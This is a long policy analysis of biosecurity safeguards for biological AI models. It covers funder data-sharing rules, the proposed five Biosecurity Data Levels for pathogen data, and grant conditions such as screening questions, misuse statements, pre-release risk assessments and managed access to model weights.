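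Safeguard techniques for biological models are also less developed than those for chatbots. A company can train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a model that completes DNA sequences cannot detect its user's intent or refuse, as Chan and colleagues point out, so most of the protection has to come from controls around the model. They consider access control the most important of these, because it determines whether developers can enforce the others. The *International AI Safety Report* found that safeguards designed for other kinds of AI do not transfer directly to models trained on biological data, and that the proposed alternatives had received little testing.

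Sharing rules could do the most damage by discouraging access control, which may be the most useful safeguard. Advice to release a model under an unrestricted licence discourages developers from limiting who can get it. This could matter for a handful of risky models, even if it explains very little about why the other thousand lack safeguards.

Most developers who add no safeguards probably believe that their model doesn't need any. The evidence is anecdotal, but some papers state this belief outright. One AI conference's checklist includes a question about whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (2026) answers "N/A", on the grounds that it releases no new data or models "with potential societal concerns".

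*Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) also answers "N/A". The researchers explain that they built their method on existing tools, release no new pretrained generative model and tested their designs only on a computer. They add that any code they release will come with advice to have experts review the outputs and screen them for biosafety before an experiment. A survey that recorded only the "N/A", which indicates no risk, would miss this modest precaution.

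Both answers may well be right, because the question covers high-risk releases and neither paper releases a new model of that kind. Under the checklist, high-risk models should have safeguards, but researchers decide for themselves whether their model is high-risk, and answering "N/A" takes much less work than an analysis. A funder that copied this question onto a grant application should expect many similar answers.

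The belief that most models are harmless also appears largely correct. Even among the 57 advanced tools in the RAND index, about half needed no immediate action. Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This is probably the biggest reason 98% or 99% of biological AI models have no documented safeguards. The explanation fits the 13 Red tools much less well. If their developers also thought the tools were harmless, the developers were either mistaken or using a different standard from RAND's, and a lack of expertise would help explain why nobody corrected them.

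### The comparison that would settle the question

One way to test this is to compare releases of NIH-funded models with releases of other models, before and after the NIH data policy took effect in January 2023. Existing datasets cannot support this comparison. Epoch AI's 2026 database lists each paper's authors, institutions and citations but not its funders, and its coverage starts more than a year and a half after the policy took effect. The European Commission has a separate dataset of 480 models. The Joint Research Centre's *Biological AI models* (2026) describes research on those models' capabilities, computing needs and readiness for use, but not on who funded them.

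A researcher could add the missing information without starting again. Most papers list their funders in the acknowledgements, and Epoch AI's older dataset includes models from well before 2023. The researcher could combine the two, record the funders and calculate how often each group released its weights in each period.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the share of NIH-funded models with open weights rose from 15% before the policy to 30% afterwards, while the share among similar models without NIH money rose from 15% to 25%. The NIH-funded share would then probably have risen by ten percentage points without the policy, which could account for the other five. This reasoning works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, so the researcher should check that they were moving together before 2023.

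Because the policy applied to new applications, many models released in 2023 and 2024 came from older grants under the older rule. The researcher would have to sort models by the date of the grant application, since sorting by release date would make the policy's effect harder to detect. Models with several funders would also need a separate group.

Another possible comparison is between small and large NIH grants. The 2003 rule exempted smaller grants, so the new policy was a bigger change for them than for large ones. If the policy made researchers more open, openness should increase more among models built with small grants. Both groups would have NIH funding, which avoids the problem that NIH grantees may differ from other researchers.

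These comparisons could show whether the policy made models more open, but probably not whether it reduced safeguards, because there are only about 17 safeguarded models outside the frontier language models. Dividing them by funder and period would leave groups of two or three. A better way to learn why the other developers had no safeguards would be to ask a few hundred of them whether they had considered any, why they released or withheld the weights, and whether a funder's rule affected the decision. Developers won't always remember or report their motives accurately, but nobody seems to have asked them systematically.

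UKRI's new question about misuse could provide a better test of whether asking applicants about it leads to safeguards. Researchers could compare models from grants that included the question with models from earlier UKRI grants and with similar models from funders that don't ask. Documented risk assessments would be the best outcome to measure, because developers can do them for any model, open or closed, and they are so rare that an increase to even 10% would be easy to see.

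## Should funders restrict access to new pathogen data?

Funders should probably restrict access to a small part of new pathogen data, mainly measurements that link changes in human viruses to traits such as how easily they spread. The most developed proposal would sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) and tighten access as the risk rises, while leaving most biological data open. Experiments support its premise that training data shape what a model can do with viruses. The case for the lower levels is weaker because they would cover a lot of routine data. Funders also can't impose these rules on laboratories they don't fund.

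### The five levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe the levels and the controls for each. In a shorter *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) ask governments, life-science funders and other organisations to impose the restrictions. The levels' names resemble those of the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical containment, but the two systems don't correspond, so a BDL-3 dataset need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

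| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | People with an account, whose use the provider logs and monitors |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | People who have also proved their identity |
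| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | People with approval for a particular use, working in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural ones | As for BDL-3, but with advance screening and stricter checks, such as facial recognition |

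In the secure environment, researchers send their code to the data, and only checked results come out. British researchers already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study the health records of about 95% of the UK population, as Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, explained in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take the weights out of the environment. A rule about data would therefore restrict some models too, much as NIH's notice on human genomes does.

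Suppose the university group that studies a respiratory virus measures how mutations help the virus escape antibodies. Its results would be BDL-3 data, or BDL-4 if the virus came from a family that could cause a human pandemic. Vaccine researchers elsewhere could still train models on the measurements, but they would need approval first and would have to work inside the secure environment.

Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0, and that the top two levels would affect dozens of laboratories or fewer. Nobody tracks these datasets, so neither guess is based on a count, and the second looks low. Read literally, BDL-3 includes data on why HIV stops responding to a drug, which many groups study. BDL-1 is broader because it covers new genome sequences from almost any virus of animals or plants, including those that health agencies collect to track disease. Its account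 requirement and download log are a light burden, but they would affect a great many people in order to control the least dangerous restricted data.

### Why the proposal covers only new data

Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, argues that trying to remove pathogen data from the internet would probably fail and could harm research and public health systems that rely on those data. Yassif adds that most of the data needed to train future biological AI models don't exist yet, so a rule covering only new data could still matter a great deal.

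Pannu favors controlling data instead of models for practical reasons. Academic biologists build on each other's open models, and Pannu thinks getting them to accept security controls on those models would be close to impossible. The riskiest data take a laboratory, money and expertise to produce, so there are fewer producers to deal with. In *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026), Moritz Hanke, Pannu's co-author, says that limiting access to sensitive pathogen data might be "one of the most promising avenues for risk reduction" when open-weight models are so common. Controls on data and on models are compatible, and *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes similar tiers for the models.

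### Who would classify the data?

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Its rules would specify which virus families, traits and quantities of data belong at each level. Principal investigators would classify their own projects before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time, and the Board would review the most worrying experiments itself.

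Researchers who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body, as people already can with some Environmental Protection Agency decisions. The appeals process is partly a response to complaints about NIH's data access committees. The Board would also revisit the rules regularly, because both AI and methods of collecting pathogen data are changing fast. The *Science* article would make governments responsible for regularly reassessing and refining the restrictions. Neither text seems to set an interval for these reviews. A fixed interval would help, because officials have little incentive to relax a security rule once they have made it.

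The draft levels do not yet meet the proposal's own standard of clarity. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policies on dual-use research for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen in an experiment, because different people will judge differently. Yet they define each of their restricted levels by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They acknowledge that the Board would have to turn these definitions into objective rules. Until then, two universities could put the same dataset at different levels.

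Asking funders to run the system also creates some tension. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter and think NIH is poorly placed to be one because it funds the scientists it would oversee. But they accept that NIH or a similar body abroad should write the first version of the rules if Congress is slow. They point out that NIH did this for research on human subjects and for genetic engineering, long before any general law. A funder that followed their advice could at least send appeals to people outside the agency.

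### What would change in a DMS Plan?

NIH would have to change the sentence in the fourth element of its 2026 form about the "ethical, legal, or technical factors" that limit sharing. It could add biosecurity to those factors and ask for the dataset's level. The respiratory virus group might then write: "The antibody measurements are BDL-3 data, and approved users will be able to analyse them in a secure environment."

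NIH would also need to explain how applicants should answer the first question, on whether there will be "maximum appropriate sharing". If controlled access is the most sharing appropriate for BDL-3 data, the group can truthfully answer yes. The fifth element covers access controls only for data from human participants, so NIH would have to extend it or add a question.

Other parts of the process would need little change. NIH already asks applicants to list the species their data will come from, which would help staff notice a pathogen project that had claimed BDL-0. But grantees can now change their data-sharing plans without permission, so NIH would have to require approval for changes to a project's BDL. Otherwise a group could promise controlled access in its application and post the data openly a year later.

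### Do training data shape what a model can do?

ESM3's developers trained versions of their protein model with and without virus proteins, and the version without them did noticeably worse on virus tasks. The Evo 2 team had no unfiltered version to compare, but Pannu, who worked on the model, said Evo 2's performance on virus tasks was effectively random.

The most detailed evidence comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, using the design of the widely used ESM-2 family, and removed different amounts of virus data from the training set. Removing all virus proteins made every model worse at filling in hidden parts of virus proteins, but made almost none worse at doing so for other proteins. The largest model's predictions of the effects of mutations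 in viruses also became less accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results, its score fell by an average of 0.12 across 31 sets of virus measurements but hardly changed across 186 sets from other organisms.

Two of the researchers' results support a narrow rule. First, they removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the data. In the second-largest model, this caused nearly two-thirds as much performance loss on virus proteins as removing all virus proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. Second, when they removed only some virus families, performance dropped mainly on those families. A funder could therefore restrict data on a few families without greatly harming models' performance on the rest.

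But the study is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities. In the mutation test, the researchers could be confident of a drop in only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. They used one model design and trained each model once. They measured how well models handle virus proteins, and no accepted test converts such a score into a risk of harm. They did not test the proposal's main assumption, that laboratory measurements of traits matter more than sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough that way.

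Further training on the missing data can restore almost all of the lost ability, so the proposal is to control the data at the source.

### Would the levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. The most specific published criticism, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), is a blog post from the University of Virginia about how well this exception would have worked in early 2020, when nobody yet knew how serious the outbreak was.

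Scientists openly shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, researchers around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech chose their vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the laboratory data from those months would probably have been classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel, possibly meeting for the first time, would have had to decide whether to release the data without knowing the scale of the threat.

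The levels would have affected vaccine design much less than research on how the virus escapes antibodies. The genome would have been BDL-1, so a vaccine designer would have needed only an account to download it. Designers also relied on earlier research showing that the spike protein was important in the related SARS virus, and a rule on datasets would not have stopped them from reading that conclusion in a paper. Pannu notes that designing the vaccine on a computer was quick, and that clinical trials and distribution took far longer. The levels might therefore have delayed the first vaccines only slightly. Scientists tracking which mutations helped the virus escape antibodies would have been worse off, because the most restrictive levels are meant for that kind of data.

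Even a short delay could matter, since a week lost at the start of a pandemic may not be recovered. The blog post generally praises the proposal but calls for an exception that doesn't depend on committees deliberating while a virus spreads. One option is a rule, written in advance, that lifts restrictions on data about a new human virus as soon as a health agency reports sustained spread, unless the Board objects. Funders could also approve virologists before any outbreak, so that they already have access when one begins. Some of the proposed checks would have to be dropped in an emergency anyway, such as the system for recognising users by how they type, which needs months of data on each person.

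An outbreak exception would also permanently open data on viruses that have already shown they can cause a pandemic, since anything released during the emergency stays public afterwards. This is probably worth accepting, because the benefit of fast sharing during a pandemic is much more certain than the harm from later misuse. But the levels would then mostly protect data on viruses that have not yet caused a major outbreak.

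### Would the data that stay open be enough?

A developer who wants to train a model on viruses already has plenty of public data. Maiwald and colleagues say that most of the relevant data are public for protein models like the ones they studied. Restricting new data would do little to limit what such models can learn now. The value of restrictions depends on future datasets being much more informative than existing ones, as both Yassif and Pannu expect them to be. That is plausible for large automated experiments that measure thousands of variants in the same way, but nobody has shown how much more a model would learn from them.

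Models could also learn about restricted viruses from unrestricted organisms, because all living things share some biology. Maiwald and colleagues found that, as their models got larger, those trained without virus proteins improved at predicting the effects of virus mutations only about 36% as much as those trained on virus data, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. The restrictions would therefore probably reduce this ability without eliminating it, and a future model that generalised better could make them even less effective.

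Risk can also come from combining datasets. EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, warns that someone could combine records that look harmless individually and infer characteristics of a pathogen that no single repository reveals. A classification made before a project starts cannot anticipate every later combination. Monitoring who downloads what might catch some of them, which is the best argument for keeping logs at BDL-1.

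If these gaps led officials to restrict more and more data, the harm to research would grow quickly. The National Academies observe that the most competitive AI systems are trained on enormous volumes of general data. Yassif leaves open how broad the restrictions should be, including whether controlling data linked to human pathogens will be enough. For now, the evidence favours starting with narrow restrictions, because removing a small set of data had a measurable effect in the experiments and the benefit of each further restriction is less clear.

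### Smaller laboratories and poorer countries

Secure environments are expensive, especially if they need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with usage fees covering its running costs. They don't say who would pay for researchers abroad. A fee that is trivial for a large American university could exclude a virologist in a poor country, who might also find it harder to prove their credentials.

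Restrictions that made it hard for scientists to use data their own countries had shared would be unfair, and could also make the world less safe. Pannu points out that global influenza tracking depends on national laboratories choosing to submit their sequences. Countries might submit fewer if their own scientists then had trouble using them. If NIH extended its ban on institutions in countries of concern to virus data, it could also exclude scientists in a country where an outbreak began.

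Shared platforms could still help some of these researchers. A laboratory with no computing cluster can do little with a huge public dataset, but a platform that supplies both data and computing power would let it train models it could not train today. Pannu expects researchers to benefit from having the data in one place. Whether scientists in poorer countries benefit will depend on fee waivers and on who checks credentials, and a funder could settle both before restricting access. Researchers at wealthy universities face a different problem. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post on the same University of Virginia blog, notes that promotion committees reward openly released software and models, and are unlikely to value a restricted release as highly. Scientists who restrict their data could easily lose credit in the same way.

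### Research that funders don't pay for

Pannu says that outsiders know far less about private research than about government-funded work, so it is hard to judge how much risky data a grant condition would miss. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to apply to every scientist in the country, which would require a law.

Foreign laboratories are an even harder problem, because anyone can download data that a single country leaves open. According to the proposal, the scheme can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological research adopt similar rules. The proposal describes this as difficult but possible, since no country gains from spreading the ability to make pandemic viruses. Pannu argues that China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic, because a virus that spreads between people is a poor weapon for a state that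 can't protect its own population.

Even so, funders may have more influence over data than over models. Universities and companies in many countries build biological AI models, but most of the data at the higher levels come from the United States, according to Lawfare's notes on a discussion of the proposal. If a few dozen American laboratories produce most of these data and many of them depend on NIH, a grant condition could cover a large share of the data. Funders should check this before relying on it. NIH could search its awards for projects that would produce BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, which would also test Pannu's guess about the number of laboratories.

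### Support and official responses

Some reports overstated support for the proposal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the *Science* article by Bloomfield and colleagues, those researchers had endorsed an earlier, more general appeal, written after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. That appeal called for a system to control access to data, among other measures. Four of the article's authors had endorsed it, as had Yassif. The organisers required only 10% of attendees to support the appeal before accepting it, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

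The appeal's abstract (Bromberg, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*) lists tiered access among the strategies in recent research, but warns that many possible safeguards "have yet to be developed and/or adequately evaluated". The endorsement is therefore good evidence that many scientists accept some control over data, but not that they agree with these five levels.

Since February 2026, other groups have taken up the general idea. In April, EBRC asked Congress to set up a pilot programme for managed access to biological data, and asked White House science officials to write a single agreement for data users. In August, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats, included recommendations on governing biological data (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026).

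Official responses are harder to find. The closest is probably the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the Maiwald study, which institute staff helped to write. The researchers call their findings "encouraging" for controls on data, but that is their own conclusion and not British policy. No government or major funder seems to have adopted the levels by early December 2026.

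## What biosecurity conditions could funders attach to grants for building models?

Funders could ask every applicant a short screening question, require a paragraph on misuse in the data plan, require a risk assessment before release, or require managed access to the finished model. Each condition is more demanding than the one before it and should apply to fewer projects. Funders could introduce the screening question and the paragraph soon because they would take little work, but both depend on applicants' honesty and knowledge. Risk assessments and managed access could prevent more harm, but there is no agreement on how to test a biological AI model or what result should stop its release.

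| Condition | What triggers it? | Who judges? | What evidence do they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening question | Every application | The applicant, with spot checks by the funder | A description of the model and its training data |
| Misuse paragraph | A worrying answer to the screening question | The funder's staff, with outside advice | The release plan and the reasons for it |
| Risk assessment before release | Sensitive training data or exceptional scale | An independent evaluator | Tests of the finished model |
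| Managed access | A worrying assessment | The funder sets the level; the model's host checks users | Test results, then users' identities and purposes |

### A screening question

Funders should use the screening question to ask for facts about the project, because applicants may be poor judges of its risk. Most developers probably believe that their models are harmless, and many biologists know little about weapons. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the National Academies' April 2025 workshop that he had not known about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, until he joined a federal biosecurity board.

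An applicant could answer yes or no to three questions:

- Will you train an AI model on biological data, or adapt an existing one?
- Will it learn from new laboratory data on how a virus or toxin spreads, causes harm or evades immunity?
- Will it design molecules or organisms very different from those in nature?

The next condition would apply if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. Those two are based on risk factors that Carter and Butchello list in their framework for managed access. Another risk factor in the framework is whether a model works across many kinds of organism.

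Pannu and colleagues would object to a question that named particular pathogens. Biologists can now move traits from one organism to another, so a list of pathogens soon goes out of date and gives false reassurance. They want evaluators to look at what a model can do instead. But applicants can't test a model they haven't built, though they usually know what data they will use. A funder therefore probably has to screen applications by the data they will use, then test the model's abilities at the end.

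The questions would take most applicants a couple of minutes. Their main weakness is that an honest applicant can answer no and still build something dangerous. Lu and Lewis's *Governance strategies for biological AI* describes a drug-discovery model that normally penalised toxic molecules. When its developers changed it to reward toxicity, it proposed more than 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Questions about a project's purpose would not have revealed this risk. NIH staff could catch some wrong answers by checking a sample against the project summaries, but they couldn't catch uses nobody had thought of.

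### A misuse paragraph in the data plan

Applicants whose answers raised a concern would add a paragraph to their DMS Plan stating what the model might help someone do, which parts they intend to release, and what would make them change that intention. NIH could add this to its 2026 form as an eighth element with a 300-word limit, the same length it allows for other restrictions on sharing.

The paragraph would make applicants think about misuse while they can still easily change the project, for example by leaving some data out of training. It would also become a term of the award, along with the rest of the plan. A grantee who later wanted to withhold the weights could then cite a reason the funder had already approved, instead of explaining a broken promise to share them. Pannu and colleagues want developers to disclose their planned safeguards before they start training, and a DMS Plan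 is a convenient place for this.

NIH programme staff would judge the paragraph, since they already review the plans. They would need to know what similar models can do and whether the proposed release would add much. A few specialists could advise staff across all of NIH's institutes.

This condition could easily produce boilerplate, with applicants copying a paragraph about "responsible release" from earlier successful proposals. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, suggested at the workshop that researchers could register their risk analyses with funders and receive academic credit for them. Credit might encourage better analyses, particularly if other groups could read and cite them, although the most detailed ones might be too dangerous to publish.

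NIH would also have to require approval for changes to this paragraph, which it no longer does for the rest of the plan. According to The Academy's *Academy Update* (2026), a newsletter from an association that promotes medical-imaging research, NIH no longer requires a plan at all for its career development awards. A young scientist could build a risky model on one of those awards without ever seeing the question.

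### A risk assessment before release

A risk assessment would test the finished model before anyone published its weights. The best-known proposal for deciding which models need one is from August 2024. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, argue that most biological AI models should face no such requirement. They would start with models that meet either of two conditions:

- The developers used very large amounts of biological data and computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations.
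- The developers used less computing power but trained the model on especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

The computing threshold is a thousand times the level at which the revoked 2023 executive order required developers of biological models to report. Few university projects are likely to reach it, so the condition on data would matter much more for grantees.

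Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to give a federal agency the power to test these models and impose safety measures, regardless of who funded the models. A funder has no such power over models it doesn't fund, but it could require the same test as a condition of its grants. The evaluator should be independent of both the grantee and the officials who chose the project, since both have reasons to want the model to pass.

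The tests would measure whether the model could plausibly help somebody make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade immunity and treatments. Evaluators often test chatbots with written questions, but most biological AI models can't answer those. The Evo 2 team instead adapted ProteinGym, a standard benchmark for how well models predict the effects of mutations. A laboratory could check a model's designs more reliably by making them, but making a dangerous virus would create the risk that the test is meant to prevent. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest proxies, such as testing whether an AI-controlled laboratory can make a harmless pathogen.

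Both groups want evaluators to set thresholds in advance and decide what will happen if a model crosses them. Otherwise, researchers who had spent three years on a model would be tempted to explain away a bad result. Bloomfield and colleagues also want officials to presume openness and restrict a model only if the test results justify it.

Testing would take far more time and money than writing a paragraph, and few university groups know how to do it. Lu and Lewis warn that making developers responsible for reducing risk can burden innovation. They suggest that governments define standard tests and offer a central assessment service, which governments could then require developers to use. A funder that required testing before such a service existed would mostly be paying grantees to invent their own tests.

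An assessment could also miss changes that other people make to a model afterwards. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data and then published the weights. Within weeks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were from a harmless family, but somebody else could have chosen a dangerous one. Evaluators would have to test a model both as they receive it and after some cheap extra training.

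### Managed access to the finished model

Carter and Butchello divide biological AI tools into four risk levels and set looser rules for hosted versions, which stay on the developer's machines.

| Risk level | Their example | Who could download the full model? | Who could use a hosted version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
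| 2: low | A general model of DNA or proteins that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | A model that redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

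The checks would get stricter as the risk rises. At level 2, a host would confirm an email address and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Where users need a reason for access, the host might also check a government identity document and look for publications. Where they need a specific project, it would check grant documents or contact a colleague. DNA suppliers often go further before they fill a risky order.

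Under the framework, only level 1 models should be fully open, so the Arc Institute should have checked who was downloading Evo 2's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave a model open unless a test showed it was dangerous. Their approach seems better for grant conditions, because requiring a user registry for every general protein model would affect many harmless projects. Funders could still use the framework's upper levels for models that fail an assessment.

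Running managed access would cost money for years. Carter and Butchello's interviewees mentioned computing, software maintenance, legal fees for licences and staff to check users. Even the simple checks at level 2 could be hard to keep up for institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. A three-year grant can't pay a university to vet users in year ten, so a funder that requires managed access should probably offer somewhere to host the model. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide cheap or free computing, pay for new platforms where necessary, and commission standard licences.

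Hosting the model also helps prevent leaks. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the workshop that tiered policies are very difficult to implement effectively because "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control". That is true of a model that users can download, and a licence that forbids sharing won't stop somebody who is planning an attack. It is much less true of a hosted model, although a hacker or a dishonest employee could still steal the weights.

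Managed access could also exclude legitimate users, including those in poorer countries who struggle to prove their credentials. Some foreign scientists might not use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said scientists might not want to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts.

### The four conditions applied to a vaccine-design model

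The university group that studies a respiratory virus plans to train its model on new laboratory data, so it would answer yes to the first two screening questions and have to write a paragraph about misuse. The group might explain how predicting which mutations evade antibodies would help vaccine designers but could also help an attacker. It might then say that it will test the model before deciding whether to publish the weights.

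Whether the model needed an assessment would depend partly on the virus. New data on a virus that could cause a pandemic would meet the second condition in the 2024 proposal, while data on a mild cold virus probably would not. In either case, evaluators could test for a specific ability. Pannu and colleagues list examples of dangerous abilities that biological AI models might acquire, and they consider only one, generating viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and validated. The evaluators could hide some of the group's measurements, have the model predict them, and compare its accuracy with that of models anyone can already download. Restricting the model would achieve little if it were no more accurate than those.

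If the model did much better and the virus was dangerous, it would closely match the level 4 example. Vaccine researchers could use a hosted version after giving a reason, but they would need a specific project to download the weights.

A group that restricts access to its model's weights would also have to restrict the measurements it trained the model on, since another laboratory could use them to train an equivalent model. Funders should therefore decide on access to the data and the weights together, perhaps using the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels for the data.

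### How much work would this create?

The strongest practical objection is that thousands of harmless projects would face more paperwork. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round, excluding some small-business grant applications, and reviewed a record 33,640 for the May 2026 round. With three rounds a year, that is roughly 100,000 applications a year.

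The rest of the estimate depends on assumptions, some of them guesses:

- Two per cent of applicants, or 2,000 a year, give answers that call for a misuse paragraph. This is probably too high, since Epoch AI found only about 1,200 biology models worldwide in a survey going back to September 2024.
- NIH collects the paragraph only from applicants who are close to being funded, and one in five of the 2,000 gets that far.
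- Five per cent of those 400 projects need an assessment before release. RAND and its partner put about 2.5% of the tools they found in their two higher-concern groups, though they fully assessed only 57.
- A quarter of the assessed models need managed access.

| Condition | Number a year | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening question | 100,000 applications | 2 minutes | 3,300 |
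| Misuse paragraph | 400 projects | 2 hours to write, 30 minutes to review | 1,000 |
| Risk assessment | 20 models | 100 hours | 2,000 |
| Managed access | 5 models | 200 hours a year | 1,000 |

The total is about 7,300 hours in the first year, or roughly four full-time jobs across NIH and all the universities that apply to it. This excludes computing, legal fees and any delay to research. If every applicant had to write the paragraph and staff had to read them all, that condition alone would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 full-time jobs. The burden therefore depends much more on how many people each condition applies to than on how demanding it is.

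The screening question takes the most time because everyone has to answer it. If university officials spent another eight minutes checking each answer, it would take almost 17,000 hours. NIH should keep the question short enough that nobody needs to check most of the answers. Managed access takes little time at first, but the hours add up because somebody still has to vet the users of old models. After ten years, NIH might be supporting 50 such models, which would take 10,000 hours a year, more than the other three conditions combined.

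### Would funders know a dangerous model when they saw one?

Participants in the National Academies' workshop doubted that funders could judge these risks alone. Brase said that government funders may lack the motivation or expertise to do so, and would look to research institutions for guidance. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, said that funders are less able to analyse a project's risks than the researchers who know it best. But Imperiale noted that researchers tend to be optimistic about their work and often don't see its dangers. Gibson did not want to make researchers responsible for running a tiered-access system.

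These views suggest a division of work in which researchers describe their model, specialists judge what it might do, and the funder enforces the decision. A shared panel would suit this better than separate experts at every funder, since by the estimate above, NIH would see only about 20 difficult cases a year. NIH staff could act on the panel's advice without changing a project's peer-review score. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), the agency already wants its institutes to consider reviewers' verdicts alongside their own priorities and budgets, instead of relying on cut-off scores.

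Unclear thresholds are harder to deal with. Pannu and colleagues found no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures, so evaluators have little to compare a new result with. Some workshop participants also worried that fixed measures of risk could deter important research, such as work on treatments and vaccines. A funder could first test models from a few volunteers and publish the reasoning behind each decision, without the hazardous details. This would take longer than announcing a numerical threshold, but one chosen now would probably be arbitrary.

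Funders have good reason to hold back on mandatory restrictions until thresholds exist, but much less reason to avoid the screening question, because the answers would show how many projects are likely to need a threshold.

### Could other scientists still check the results?

Restricting a model makes it harder for other scientists to check the work behind it. Many workshop participants defended open sharing for much the same reasons as NIH, and Gibson called it central to Dryad's work. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press thought computational work could follow Horizon Europe's principle for data, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary".

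Outsiders can partly check a hosted model by giving it new inputs, comparing its predictions with their own measurements and looking for errors. They can't inspect its weights or be sure that the host hasn't changed the model since the paper came out. Carter and Butchello want hosts to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for full access wherever possible, so a scientist trying to replicate a finding could still get the weights. The host could also keep a permanent copy of each published version, which would make findings easier to check than when authors only promise to send their files "on request".

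Sever also suggested releasing some information first and deciding later whether to reveal more. A group might publish its paper and a hosted model, then release the weights a year later if nothing worrying had emerged. Brase replied that this doesn't work well for some products, such as a biological design system, because people either have access or they don't. A hosted version partly solves that problem, though it would frustrate scientists who want to adapt the model to their own data. Some hosts let users adapt a model without seeing its weights.

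Journals could make it difficult for grantees to comply. Carter and Butchello found that most journals and many funders require data and tools to be openly available, and several of the developers they interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what to release. A grant condition could strengthen a researcher's position in those negotiations. But funders should agree on exceptions with the main journals before they impose managed access, or their grantees will struggle to publish.

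### Would the work move elsewhere?

Burdensome conditions could push some projects to companies or countries without them. Patangay told the workshop that computational work is easier to move than laboratory work, so someone could evade controls by setting up elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules to cover companies as well as grantees because they expect companies to build a growing share of the leading models as computing costs rise.

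In 2024, the United States was in a strong position to set such conditions. Of 59 publications in a database of biological models, 58% had at least one author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models that took the most computing power to train. These data are old for such a fast-moving field, and developers in China, the other main source of models, could keep building them without American funding.

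How much work moved elsewhere would depend on which condition a funder imposed. Hardly anyone would give up an NIH grant to avoid a two-minute question, and those who moved to a British or European funder would face questions about misuse there too. Managed access is more likely to drive people away, but it would apply to only a few models. A model that moved from a university to a company could become less open, because the company might restrict it for commercial reasons, as many already do with their own tools, though outsiders might never test it.

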